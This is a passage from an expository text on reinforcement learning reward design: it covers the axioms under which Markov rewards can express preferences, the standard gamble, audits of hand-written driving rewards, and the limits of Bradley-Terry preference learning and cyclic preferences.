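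The proof relies on the fact that a VNM utility is unique up to a positive affine transformation. Fix a step t and score each lottery L by u(tL). This score averages over mixtures just as u does, and by memorylessness it ranks the lotteries in the same order. It is therefore a second VNM utility for the same preferences, so it can differ from u only by a positive multiplier and a constant:

u(tL) = r(t) + m(t) · u(L), with m(t) > 0.

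With the empty trace at 0, r(t) is the utility of a run that consists of t alone. The multiplier m(t) scales everything that comes later. Three steps have the utility

r(t₁) + m(t₁) r(t₂) + m(t₁) m(t₂) r(t₃).

Two numbers for each kind of step now replace one number for each trace.

Suppose a designer values each parcel delivered half as much as the one before, so that n parcels are worth 1 − (½)ⁿ. Each delivery then has a reward of ½ and a multiplier of ½, and memorylessness holds. Now suppose that n parcels are worth √n instead. Each parcel is still worth less than the one before, but the designer's willingness to gamble now depends on how many parcels the robot has already delivered. At the start, one certain delivery is worth 1 and an even chance of three deliveries or none is worth 0.87, so the robot should choose the certain delivery. After one delivery, the same options have expected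 utilities of 1.41 and 1.5, so it should gamble. The second designer's preferences satisfy the four axioms and have a utility over traces, but no reward and multiplier for each step can reproduce it.

People break memorylessness in a similar way when they choose between delayed rewards. Bowling and colleagues mention someone who prefers $110 in 101 days to $100 in 100 days but, after the 100 days have passed, prefers $100 immediately to $110 a day later. Adding the same 100-day wait before both options changes which one the person prefers.

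Memorylessness also simplifies the agent. After a past with utility c and combined multiplier k, the agent should maximise c + kU, where U is the expected utility of the rest of the trace. Since k is positive, neither c nor k affects which continuation is best. So if the current state determines the chances of what happens next, and endless runs have well-defined values, some optimal policy depends only on the current state.

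### A plain sum

The usual total in reinforcement learning has no such multipliers, apart perhaps from a fixed discount, but memorylessness doesn't rule them out. Suppose an inspection robot can reach a greenhouse by a path, worth 1, or through brambles, which is quicker and worth 2. The brambles scratch its lens, so everything afterwards counts a tenth as much. The photographs it then takes would otherwise be worth 10. The brambles are the better first leg, but the whole trip through them is worth 2 + 0.1 × 10 = 3, against 1 + 10 = 11 by the path.

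Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh rule this out with an axiom called additivity. It lets the designer replace one past, g, with another, h, inside a single branch of two lotteries:

p·gL + (1 − p)N ≽ p·gM + (1 − p)K exactly when p·hL + (1 − p)N ≽ p·hM + (1 − p)K.

If N and K are the same, they cancel by independence, and additivity reduces to memorylessness. If they differ, the designer is comparing the gap between L and M with the gap between N and K, and additivity requires that the past not change the size of the gap between L and M.

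Additivity implies that the multiplier m(t) must be 1. Trivially, ½h + ½∅ ~ ½∅ + ½h. Additivity lets us put the step t in front of the first item on each side, which gives ½th + ½∅ ~ ½t + ½h. In terms of utilities, r(t) + m(t)u(h) = r(t) + u(h), so m(t) = 1 for any continuation h whose utility isn't 0.

The designer now needs to compare only runs that begin in one fixed state. The utility of any later stretch is the utility of the whole run minus the utility of the part before it, so these comparisons determine the utility of every stretch reachable from that state. A plain sum of rewards can also have the same effect as a fixed discount. If a run has a 10% chance of ending after each step, later rewards count as much as they would under a discount factor of 0.9.

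An even stronger axiom, path-obliviousness, makes only the first and last states matter. Utility is then the difference φ(end) − φ(start) for some function φ of states. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh think this axiom suits chess, where only the result counts, but not figure skating. It wouldn't suit the delivery robot either, unless the last state recorded whether the robot had hurt anybody on the way.

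### Comparing differences in utility

Bowling and colleagues reach a similar formula with a single axiom that covers both plain sums and discounts. They first show that preferences can express how much better one lottery is than another. Suppose A is better than B by α times as much as C is better than D:

u(A) − u(B) = α[u(C) − u(D)].

Moving the negative terms across gives u(A) + αu(D) = u(B) + αu(C). Dividing by 1 + α turns the coefficients into probabilities, so the statement becomes an indifference between two mixtures:

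1/(1 + α) A + α/(1 + α) D ~ 1/(1 + α) B + α/(1 + α) C.

For the delivery robot, the utility gap between a late delivery and staying in the depot was three times the gap between an on-time delivery and a late one. With α = 3, the left-hand mixture is a late delivery, and the right-hand mixture is a 3/4 chance of an on-time delivery and a 1/4 chance of staying in the depot. With utilities of 1 for on time, 0.75 for late and 0 for the depot, both mixtures have an expected utility of 0.75, so the designer is indifferent between them.

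The new axiom, temporal γ-indifference, applies this to a step t. It says that t has a number γ(t), from 0 to 1, such that the gap between tA and tB is always γ(t) times the gap between A and B. Writing γ for γ(t), the condition on preferences is

1/(1 + γ) tA + γ/(1 + γ) B ~ 1/(1 + γ) tB + γ/(1 + γ) A.

Letting B be the empty trace gives u(tA) = r(t) + γ(t)u(A). Conversely, any utility of that form satisfies the axiom. This gives the Markov reward theorem: preferences satisfy the four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms and temporal γ-indifference if and only if each step can be assigned a reward and a discount so that the expected discounted total reward ranks all lotteries as the preferences do.

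If two runs are equally likely and exactly one will start with a wait at a gate, the axiom with γ = 1 requires the designer not to care which run gets the wait, even if one is an urgent delivery and the other is routine. If γ is 1 at every step, the agent maximises total reward without discounting. This also covers maximising the long-run average, because a policy with a higher average eventually has a higher total. A constant γ below 1 gives ordinary discounting, and a γ of 0 ends an episode.

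Additivity holds exactly when γ is 1 at every step. Memorylessness holds exactly when γ is positive at every step, and γ may exceed 1. Bowling and colleagues also allow γ = 0 in the second equivalence, which seems to be a slip. A step with γ = 0 makes all continuations after it equally good, which violates memorylessness unless the designer was already indifferent between them.

To find the numbers, they ask only about the empty trace, each single step, and each step taken twice, which makes nine traces for the sweeping robot. Since u(tt) = r(t) + γ(t)r(t), the discount is u(tt)/r(t) − 1, although a step with a reward of exactly 0 would need to be followed by a different step. The procedure assumes the fifth axiom, and nine answers aren't enough to check whether it holds for longer traces.

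### The cliff

Most work in reinforcement learning uses one fixed discount for every step. Pitis gives an example that no fixed discount can fit. An agent walks along a cliff forever on a high, middle or low path. At each step it can drop one level, but it can never climb. Staying on the low path forever is worth 100, staying on the middle path is worth 0, and staying on the high path is worth 50. Four more routes have the following utilities:

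| Route | Utility |
|---|---|
| Middle, dropping to low at once | 80 |
| Middle, dropping to low after one more step | 70 |
| High, dropping to middle and then to low at once | 70 |
| High, doing the same after one more step | 60 |

Let the fixed discount be γ. Waiting one step on the middle path is worth its reward plus γ times 80, and the total must be 70, so the reward is 70 − 80γ. By the same reasoning, the reward for a step on the high path is 60 − 70γ. Staying on a path forever is worth its reward divided by 1 − γ. Staying on the middle path is therefore better than staying on the high path by (10 − 10γ)/(1 − γ), which is 10 for every γ below 1, although the designer thought it was 50 worse. With γ = 0.9, for example, staying on the high path is worth −30 and staying on the middle path is worth −20.

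Letting the discount vary with the step removes the problem:

| Step | Reward | Discount |
|---|---|---|
| Stay low | 10 | 0.9 |
| Drop from middle to low | −10 | 0.9 |
| Stay in the middle | 0 | 0.875 |
| Drop from high to middle | −2 | 0.9 |
| Stay high | 25 | 0.5 |

Staying high forever is now worth 25/(1 − 0.5) = 50, and the other utilities also come out right.

Pitis derives discounts of this kind for prospects, which he defines as pairs of a state and a policy. The designer's preferences must ignore actions that the agent never gets to take, and must satisfy two further axioms. Dynamic consistency requires the designer to rank later plans the same way just before an action and just after it, while the next state is still uncertain. Horizon continuity requires the utility of switching from one policy to another to approach that of never switching as the agent delays the switch longer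 and longer.

These axioms allow a discount above 1 at some steps. Suppose the discount for staying high is 1.2, but half the time the agent trips and lands on the middle path, from which it drops to the low one. The utility X of trying to stay high satisfies X = 25 + 1.2(0.5X + 0.5 × 80), so X is 182.5. The total would grow without limit if the agent never tripped, but the chance of that is zero. Earlier economists ruled out discounts above 1 by assuming that every conceivable trace has a utility within fixed bounds. Pitis replies that a designer needn't evaluate impossible sequences, such as a chess game in which White plays the same pawn move forever.

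A fixed discount can still produce the right behaviour. Pitis proves that for any γ below 1, exactly one reward function assigns the correct utility to the optimal policy and to every one-step departure from it. On the cliff, γ = 0.9 correctly leads the agent down to the low path. But the agent can choose wrongly when it can't follow the optimal policy. Suppose a rockfall blocks the way from the middle path to the low one. The agent on the high path compares −30 for staying with −2 + 0.9 × (−20) = −20 for dropping. It therefore drops, although the designer's utilities are 50 for staying and −2 for dropping.

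### Locking exactly one door

In 2021, David Abel and colleagues described tasks as sets of acceptable policies, as rankings of policies, and as rankings of traces of a fixed length. For each kind of description, they found a task that no Markov reward can express. As Abel and Ho explain in *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026), a reward expresses a set of acceptable policies if every policy in the set has a higher expected return from the start than every policy outside it.

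One counterexample, called "steady-state", is a pair of policies that differ only in how they act in a state neither reaches. Bowling and colleagues exclude it by assumption, so the problem does not come from any of the five axioms.

The other kind, "entailment", does violate an axiom. There are two states with the same two actions, and a policy is acceptable if it takes different actions in the two states. For example, a robot passes two doors each night and must lock exactly one, leaving the other open so that people can get out. If it has locked the first door, leaving the second open must be better than locking it. Under the new axiom, temporal γ-indifference, a past can shrink the gap between two continuations but can't change which is better, so leaving the second door open must also be better when nothing has come before. If the robot has left the first door open, the same reasoning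 shows that locking the second is better when nothing has come before. Both can't be true, so no choice of discounts satisfies the axiom.

These preferences are clear and have a simple utility on traces, with 1 for exactly one locked door and 0 for anything else. But the value of the second action depends on the first, and a Markov reward can't represent that dependence.

### Comparing ways to state an objective

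Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate proved in 2023 that Markov rewards can't express certain multi-objective tasks, attitudes to risk, or "modal" tasks, which concern what is possible. Keeping a way back to the depot open would be a modal task, and a reward chosen before anyone has seen the building can't depend on whether a way back exists. Their work used occupancy measures, which give the expected number of times a policy takes each step, with later occurrences discounted. The policy's expected return is the sum, over all steps, of each step's reward times that number.

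Expected return is therefore linear in the occupancy measure, which explains many of the failures. Suppose a hospital robot can make ten deliveries to one ward, ten to another, or five to each, and the designer wants the worse-served ward to do as well as possible. The three policies score 0, 0 and 5. The occupancy measure of the even policy lies halfway between the other two, so any Markov reward gives it the average of their returns and so can't rank it above both.

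Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, compared 17 ways of stating an objective and settled all 289 ordered pairs. One counts as at least as expressive as another if, in every finite environment, it can produce every ranking of policies that the other can. They considered only policies that depend on the current state. Some of the main cases are as follows:

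| Objective | What it maximises | A preference it can't express |
|---|---|---|
| Markov reward | Expected sum with a fixed discount | Lock exactly one of two doors |
| Limit average reward | Average reward per step in the long run | One that depends only on how the run begins |
| Linear temporal logic | Probability that a formula about the run is true | A strict ranking of three deterministic policies in a deterministic world |
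| Reward machine | Discounted sum, with a finite memory | Never press the button, and treat any chance of pressing it as equally bad |
| Any function of the trace | Expected value | Reach the goal with probability at least 0.5, and don't care beyond that |

A temporal logic formula, built from words such as "always", "eventually" and "until", is either true or false of a trace. The button example depends on endless runs, in which a policy that presses the button with probability p at each step will eventually press it if p is even slightly above zero. The policy therefore scores 1 on the formula "never press the button" when p is zero and 0 otherwise. With a fixed discount below 1, a policy's value changes smoothly with p, so it can't make that jump.

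This limit comes from the fixed discount. Suppose pressing the button has a reward of −1 and a discount of 0, and every other step has a reward of 0 and a discount of 1. The total is then −1 if the robot ever presses the button and 0 otherwise. Subramani and colleagues leave such step-dependent discounts to future work, so their ranking understates what Bowling and colleagues' rewards can express.

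The last row of the table, VNM utility for traces, covers the four rows above it because each of them gives a whole trace one number. Subramani and colleagues also prove that VNM utility is no more expressive than a function applied to a discounted total of Markov rewards. The rewards can be chosen so that the total identifies the trace. For example, if the sweeping robot's four possible steps have rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 and the discount is 0.1, the digits of a total such as 1.342… show which steps it took, in order. The function can then recover the trace from the total and return any utility for it. This settles a question about expressive power, but hardly anyone would want to train an agent on such an objective.

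Objectives that break independence, such as the probability threshold, are above utilities for traces in the order, and rankings that no real-valued function can represent, such as lexicographic ones, are higher still. The order does not measure how hard an objective is to optimise. Subramani and colleagues suspect that none of the formalisms at the top is tractable in general.

### Adding memory

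When preferences satisfy the four axioms but not the fifth, the usual fix is to include more of the past in the state. The robot with two doors needs one extra bit to record whether it locked the first. The designer who values n parcels at √n needs a running count of parcels. After ten steps there are at most eleven possible counts, far fewer than the number of traces.

In 2025, Bernardo Ávila Pires and colleagues built on the idea of a running record in their work on distributional dynamic programming, which estimates the whole distribution of an agent's future return rather than only its average. They combined this with a "stock" that tracks what the agent has accumulated so far. According to Abel and Ho, this allows goals such as keeping a total within a given range. A plain sum of rewards can't express that goal, because one more unit helps when the total is below the range but hurts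 when it is already at the top.

A reward machine is a more general memory. It has a finite set of internal states, a rule for moving between them after each step, and a reward function for each move. For the doors, it would start in a neutral state and move to "first locked" or "first open". In "first locked" it would reward leaving the second door open, and in "first open" it would reward locking it. Somebody has to design the machine, and the agent has to learn about each combination of machine state and world state. A building with 1,000 positions and a machine with three states make 3,000 combinations. Tracking ten independent yes-or-no facts about the past would multiply the positions by 1,024.

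The designer can instead keep track of the earlier discounts for the agent. In Bowling and colleagues' approach, the designer multiplies each reward by all the earlier discounts before sending it, so the agent only has to add up the rewards it receives. The agent's task then looks simpler, but each reward depends on the past through that product, and an agent that can't see the product will see the same step earn different amounts on different occasions.

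How small can the memory be? Pitis's enlarged states, which merge pasts that lead to the same ranking of later policies, can be uncountably many even in a finite world. Haskell (2026), in *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, studies runs of fixed length and uses a stricter test. Two pasts count as the same only if

- they end in the same physical state;
- the decision maker is indifferent between them under every shared plan for the future;
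- they remain equivalent after every shared next step.

Haskell shows that, given his axioms, this is the smallest memory that lets the decision maker evaluate plans step by step. If this memory also determines which actions are available, and some technical conditions hold, an agent can find an optimal policy by working backwards over the enlarged states.

Suppose a customer minds a late parcel more each time it happens. The memory might then be just the number of late parcels, since nothing else in the log affects how the customer will feel next. Haskell's framework doesn't require expected utility, so it also covers people whose attitude to risk changes with their past. Under further conditions, it separates the past's effect on someone's expectations from its effect on their tastes. But the construction can't make complicated preferences simple. If every detail of the past matters, the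 smallest memory is the whole past, which grows with every step.

### Rewards as a language

Abel and Ho treat a reward function as syntax, like a sentence, and take its meaning to be a preference between policies. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself, just as a VNM utility of 7 means nothing until we know the rest of the scale. Two different reward functions can have the same meaning, as an active sentence and its passive version do. The results about Markov rewards then concern which preferences between policies such rewards can express.

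Their main example of a change in wording that keeps the meaning is reward shaping, in which a designer adds intermediate rewards to speed up learning. A runner who wants to finish a marathon in under four hours might reward herself each day she improves on the day before. If she loses no reward for getting slower, her best plan is to improve, slip back and improve again, forever. Andrew Ng and colleagues showed in 1999 how to avoid this. The extra reward must be a difference in some function φ of states, so that slipping back loses the reward that improving gained. With a discount γ, the extra reward for moving from s to s′ is γφ(s′) − φ(s). Over an endless run with bounded φ, the discounted extra rewards cancel except for −φ at the starting state, which is the same for every policy.

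Abel and Ho sometimes define the meaning of a reward as a ranking of policies and sometimes as only the optimal behaviour. Shaping preserves both. Pitis's reward for the cliff preserves the optimal behaviour but reverses the order of the high and middle paths, so it means the same as the designer's utilities only under the second definition. A designer should normally want the full ranking, because trained agents are rarely optimal and buildings change.

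The comparison with language explains why the field has stayed with Markov rewards despite their limits, though it proves nothing new about rewards. Markov rewards are easy to compute with. Abel and Ho list about a dozen languages for goals and note that one of them, average reward, is harder to compute than a discounted total.

### What "settling" the hypothesis meant

To settle the reward hypothesis, Bowling and colleagues turned Sutton's sentence into four assumptions about what its phrases mean. They proved that, under those assumptions, Markov rewards can express a goal exactly when the goal satisfies the five axioms. Sutton's claim was about all goals, so on their reading it is true only if preferences that break an axiom don't count as goals. The designer who can't weigh minutes against privacy and the one who puts safety strictly first would both dispute that.

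The answer changes under other readings of the hypothesis. It is true if a goal is just one deterministic policy that depends on the current state. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh point out that a reward of +1 for the prescribed action and −1 for any other makes that policy optimal. If the reward must come with a single fixed discount, the cliff is a counterexample even though its utilities satisfy all five axioms. None of these readings is directly relevant to the stronger claim that maximising reward is enough to produce intelligence.

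The first four axioms (completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity) restrict what the designer may want, while the fifth, temporal γ-indifference, restricts how those wants relate to the way the designer has divided a run into steps. A designer who violates the fifth axiom can often satisfy it by recording more at each step. In the extreme case, each observation contains the entire past, and the trivial reward from the start of this section becomes a Markov reward. Bowling and colleagues sketch a version of the axiom for such enlarged records that has to hold only for sequences that could occur. A designer with a VNM utility for traces can therefore always have a reward for each step, provided that somebody can store and use the memory it needs.

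## How designers obtain the numbers

To calibrate the delivery robot, the designer had to say what risk of injury would make a punctual delivery with that risk as good as a late one without it. Health economists ask people questions of this kind, but engineers rarely do. They usually write the rewards by hand or fit them to people's choices between traces.

### The standard gamble

In the standard gamble, a person chooses between living with an illness for certain and a gamble between full health and death. The interviewer varies the odds until the person finds the two options equally good. In an example from *Using Surveys to Calculate Disability-Adjusted Life-Years*, someone is indifferent when the gamble offers a 0.8 chance of full health, so living with the illness has a utility of 0.8.

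*Transhiatal vs extended transthoracic resection in oesophageal carcinoma*, a study of cancer patients, calls the method the gold standard because it involves risk. Its interviewers used a "chance board" and alternated between high and low probabilities, starting with certain health and then certain death. They also asked patients to mark each state of health on a line from 0 to 100. Patients find marking the line easier, but many researchers don't accept the marks as utilities because they involve no gamble.

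The answers to standard gambles have biases of their own. Lipman, Brouwer and Attema (2019), in *QALYs without bias?*, questioned 99 students in Rotterdam and analysed the answers of 97. The students imagined falling ill at 50 with 20 years left to live. They valued three illnesses by the standard gamble and by a second method, the time trade-off, which asks how many years of full health would be as good as 20 years with the illness. Someone who answers 13 gives the illness a value of 0.65. The two methods should agree if people maximise expected utility and value every year equally, but the standard gamble gave higher values for all three illnesses:

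| Average value | Illness 1 | Illness 2 | Illness 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard gamble | 0.750 | 0.706 | 0.518 |
| Time trade-off | 0.665 | 0.605 | 0.390 |
| Standard gamble, corrected | 0.506 | 0.456 | 0.319 |
| Time trade-off, corrected | 0.492 | 0.442 | 0.279 |

The corrections come from prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people actually choose. Most people weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain, and most give small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little. Lipman and colleagues measured both tendencies in each student. The median student weighed losses twice as heavily as gains, and 72% gave losses at least some extra weight. If a student is indifferent at probability p, the corrected utility is

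w(p) / [w(p) + λ · v(1 − p)],

where λ is the extra weight on losses, and w and v are the weights the student gives to probabilities of gains and losses. With λ = 2 and no distortion of probabilities, an answer of 0.75 becomes 0.75/(0.75 + 0.5), or 0.6.

After correction, the two methods no longer differed significantly, but there are three reasons to be cautious about the corrected values. The formula is based on the assumption that students treated the illness as their starting point, so that full health was a gain and death a loss. When the team used a standard curve for the probability weights instead of each student's own, the methods still differed. Finally, 29 students valued an illness below another that was worse in some respects and better in none.

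The robot's designer may have the same biases. If they took the late delivery as their reference point and weighed losses twice as heavily as gains, the formula lowers the late delivery's utility from 0.9995 to 0.9990. The fast policy also scores 0.999, so the careful policy's lead almost disappears. Overweighting the risk of injury would lower the utility further, but Lipman and colleagues measured probability weights only between 0.1 and 0.9, so their results are little help with a risk of one in 2,000.

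A designer who regards the extra weight on losses as a mistake should use the corrected number. If the designer endorses the extra weight, their preferences change with the starting point, and no single utility function represents those preferences.

### Rewards written by hand

A designer who chooses rewards without considering gambles has still taken a position on them, and anyone can work out what it is. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, did this for self-driving cars. They compared three traces: the car reaches its destination, it crashes halfway there, or it stays parked. If G is the total reward for a trace, the reward function is indifferent between driving and staying parked when the probability p of arriving safely satisfies

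G(parked) = p · G(arrive) + (1 − p) · G(crash).

This reverses the standard gamble, in which an interviewer uses a person's odds to find a utility. Knox and colleagues start with the utilities and calculate the odds. Suppose arriving has a utility of 10, staying parked 0, and crashing −90. Then p is 0.9, or nine safe trips for every crash. On a one-kilometre route, that is 9.5 kilometres per crash, counting the crashed trip as half a kilometre.

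The team reviewed 19 papers and examined ten closely, partly by writing to the researchers. Nine of the ten gave enough information for the calculation. In seven of those nine, a crash earned more reward than staying parked, so driving would score higher even if a crash were certain. The other two rewards did limit the acceptable crash rate, but under the stricter one, driving would still score higher than staying parked for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as a drunk driver aged 16 or 17. The drunk-driver crash rate is a rough estimate, based on police-reported crashes and a 37-fold increase in risk from alcohol, but no plausible error in it is large enough to eliminate that difference.

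The calculation is somewhat unfair because one of the nine papers was about a racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply, and because nearly all the papers discounted later rewards during training, whereas the audit used undiscounted totals. Knox and colleagues consider undiscounted totals the right way to state tasks of this kind.

The researchers had mostly chosen their numbers to make training work. Of the 19 reward functions, 13 included hints about how to drive, such as a bonus for staying near the centre of the lane. All eight teams that explained their methods had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the car drove acceptably. One reason to keep the crash penalty low is that a high one may teach a car that can't yet drive to stay parked. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a low penalty and raising it to its true value as the car improves. This keeps the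 training aid separate from what the designer wants, but the designer still has to find the true value.

One option is to express everything in money. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020, so a one-in-a-million risk of killing someone would cost $11.60. Other parts of a trip are harder to price. A reward for the share of the route completed gives the same average to a taxi that always stops halfway and one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest, even though the team would much rather use the second taxi. Someone asked to choose between the two would have noticed the problem before training began.

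### Learning a reward from comparisons

Writing a reward for a good conversation by hand would be harder still, so developers of language models usually fit one to people's choices. Judges see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. The most common way of turning these choices into rewards, described in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), uses a model that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952.

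The model assumes that odds multiply. If judges choose trace A over B with odds of 3 to 1, and B over C with odds of 2 to 1, they must choose A over C with odds of 6 to 1. Logarithms turn this multiplication into addition, so we can pick any trace as a reference and let r(A) be the logarithm of A's odds against it. For any two traces,

ln[P / (1 − P)] = r(A) − r(B),

where P is the probability that a judge chooses A over B. Solving for P gives the Bradley-Terry model:

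P = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

This is a logistic function of the difference in reward. It equals 1/2 when the rewards are equal and approaches 1 as A's advantage grows. The same formula results if judges see each trace's value with random error and the difference between the two errors follows a logistic distribution. In training, a neural network assigns a reward to each trace, and the software adjusts the network to make the judges' choices as probable as possible.

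Suppose judges compare the delivery robot's traces, 95% prefer an on-time delivery to a late one, and 99.9% prefer an on-time delivery to an injury. If an on-time delivery has a reward of 0, a late one gets −ln(0.95/0.05), or −2.94, and an injury gets −ln(0.999/0.001), or −6.91. The calibrated utilities put the policies in one order, and the learned rewards put them in the other:

| | Calibrated utility | Learned reward |
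|---|---|---|
| On time | 1 | 0 |
| Late | 0.9995 | −2.94 |
| Injury | 0 | −6.91 |
| Fast policy | 0.999 | −0.007 |
| Careful policy | 0.9995 | −2.94 |

An agent that maximised the learned reward would send the robot through the loading bay, although the designer's own preferences between gambles favour the careful policy. Both columns rank the three traces correctly, but the gaps between the learned rewards are in the wrong proportion. For the designer, the gap between an on-time delivery and an injury is 2,000 times the gap between an on-time delivery and a late one, but in the learned rewards it is only 2.3 times as large.

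### What the scale measures

The gaps between learned rewards come from how often judges disagree. Nobody asked the judges about gambles, so their attitudes to gambles can't have affected the result. If every judge prefers an on-time delivery to an injury, and the one in 1,000 who chose the injury clicked the wrong button, then −6.91 measures the rate of wrong clicks. A trace in which the robot killed someone would then also get −6.91. If 95% of judges preferred on time to late, the learned gaps could match the designer's only if fewer than one judge in 10^2,500 chose the injury.

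If the judges never disagreed about an injury, the data would not determine its reward, because lowering the reward would always improve the fit slightly. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) points out that if judges never make mistakes, their choices between outcomes reveal only an ordinal utility, which can't determine whether a risk is worth taking.

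Careless judges shrink the learned gaps in reward. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) adds to the Bradley-Terry model a number θ that represents the judge's commitment. A judge with θ = 1 follows the model exactly, and one with θ = 0 answers at random. If θ multiplies the gaps in reward and is 0.5 for every judge, only 81% will choose on time over late and 97% will choose on time over injury, so all the learned gaps are half as large. Halving every gap does no harm unless training also includes a KL penalty. Uneven care is worse because it also changes the ratio between the gaps, as when judges concentrate on questions about injuries and hurry through the ones about delays.

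### How well people's choices fit

The Bradley-Terry model also makes predictions that people's choices can contradict. With the robot's learned rewards, it predicts that 98.1% of judges will prefer a late delivery to an injury, slightly fewer than prefer an on-time delivery to an injury. If the two percentages turn out to be the same, no set of three rewards can fit all the comparisons.

For longer tasks, judges often compare short fragments of traces instead of whole ones. The usual model assumes that they judge each fragment by the sum of its rewards, but Knox and colleagues doubt this. In one of their examples, one car is speeding towards a wall but hasn't hit it yet, while another scrapes a wall as it escapes a crash. The first has the higher sum, but most people would presumably prefer the second. The team proposes that people judge by regret, which measures how far the fragment's actions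 fell short of the best ones available.

To test this, they taught people to drive a delivery van around a ten-by-ten grid. Reaching the destination earned $50 and hitting a sheep cost $50, with smaller amounts for roads, coins and roadblocks. Fifty people then gave 1,812 preferences between fragments. The regret model predicted these better, with an average loss of 0.57 (lower is better) against 0.62 for summed reward and 0.69 for a coin toss. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 57%, 54% and 50% for the answers people actually gave, so neither model is very good at predicting a single choice.

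The summed-reward and regret models agree for whole traces with the same start and no chance events. Where chance is involved, someone who judges by regret prefers a sensible decision that turned out badly to a foolish one that turned out well. They are in effect comparing lotteries, so their choices carry information about gambles. But they must be able to recognise the best decision, which is difficult. If the software fits a summed-reward model to the choices of people who judge by regret, it will treat the quality of each action as the reward. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines this problem.

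Summed reward has another weakness when the fragments are all the same length. Adding 2 to the reward for every step doesn't change any comparison, but it can turn a reward of -1 per step into a reward of +1. The van would then maximise its total reward by never arriving, rather than by reaching its destination quickly.

### Judges with different aims

Most datasets combine the choices of many judges, and the software has no information about who made which choice. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that rewards learned from such data rank traces by their Borda count, a trace's average chance of being chosen over another trace. The name comes from a voting rule that gives candidates points for each rival they beat.

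The paper's example is a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Suppose 80% of its users have high incomes and find information about grants for poorer students a slight nuisance, with a utility of −1. For the other 20%, the information has a utility of 20. The average is 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 20 = 3.2, so including the information is better than leaving it out. But users choose responses without it 80% of the time, so the learned reward favours leaving it out.

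The learned ranking can be wrong even if the majority is right about every pair. Suppose 51% of judges rank three answers A, B, C and the other 49% rank them B, C, A. A wins 51% of its comparisons with each of the others. B wins all of its comparisons with C and 49% of those with A, an average of 74.5%. B therefore gets the highest reward, even if the 51% love A and the 49% hardly care. If the developers had left C out, A would have come first.

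Siththaranjan and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, the learned rewards rank traces by their average utility if the judges' differences act like random errors that are independent and follow the same distribution for every trace. In general, though, no method can recover even that order from comparisons alone, however many there are. The assumption that the errors follow the same distribution looks especially doubtful for the robot, since people differ far more about how much a late parcel matters than about whether injuries are bad.

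Judges' preferences may also form a cycle. Pooling the preferences of judges who are each consistent can produce one, as in the design team that voted on damaged and late parcels. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) gives a similar example with three judges and three answers. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), one person can also have cyclic preferences when different qualities decide different comparisons. A single reward for each answer can't represent a cycle.

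Developers also use language models as judges, but the models' preferences can be inconsistent. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) tested them on long answers to questions and found cycles in 4.7% of cases for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tested for a subtler inconsistency. In the Bradley-Terry model, if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A must beat C at least as often as A beats B and at least as often as B beats C. Every language model tested broke this rule more than sampling error could explain. These results don't show how often people have cyclic preferences, but they do mean that replacing human judges with language models won't eliminate the problem.

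### Doing without a single reward

Several recent methods no longer assign a single number to each trace. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) describes the General Preference Model, which gives each answer a list of numbers and uses the lists to compute a score for each pair of answers. Swapping the two answers reverses the score's sign. With two numbers per answer, the score for (a₁, a₂) against (b₁, b₂) could be a₁b₂ − a₂b₁. Suppose A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87) and C = (−0.5, −0.87). Then the scores for A against B, B against C, and C against A are all 0.87. The logistic function converts 0.87 into a probability of about 70%, so each answer beats the next in the cycle about 70% of the time.

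*General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that scores comparing two traces generalise von Neumann-Morgenstern utility. If φ(h, k) is the score of trace h against trace k, the score of one lottery against another is the average of φ(h, k) when h is drawn from the first lottery and k is drawn independently from the second. When φ(h, k) = u(h) − u(k), this average is the difference between the lotteries' expected utilities, as in the ordinary theory. Other choices of φ allow cyclic preferences.

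When preferences form a cycle, no answer is best, so the software needs a different target. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* describes a method that first learns how likely people are to prefer one answer over another, then looks for a Nash equilibrium, which is a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. In the cycle above, the equilibrium policy gives A, B and C with a probability of one third each.

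Such methods deal with cycles, but they don't solve the problem with the delivery robot. Judges who compare a trace from the fast policy with one from the careful policy will nearly always see an on-time delivery and a late one, and will prefer the fast policy's trace about 95% of the time, so the equilibrium is to drive fast. The preference model still captures only how often people choose each trace, not how much a rare injury matters.

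### Asking how much people care

Designers can also ask for more than a choice between responses. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, assume that a developer's preferences between language models satisfy the four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, then prove that no method can always find the best model from simple choices between responses. Suppose one model is better on a medical question and another is better on a question of style. A developer who cares more about medicine and a developer who cares more about style could still label every pair of responses identically. A method that uses only the labels must give both developers the same model, which will be the wrong model for one of them.

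The Bradley-Terry model infers the strength of a preference from how often people disagree, which can be a poor measure. As Whitfill and Slocum note, nearly everyone will prefer a response without an obvious spelling mistake, and nearly everyone will prefer one without dangerous medical advice, so the model treats the two improvements as equally important. Most datasets also contain only one judgement for each pair, which isn't enough to calculate a rate of disagreement.

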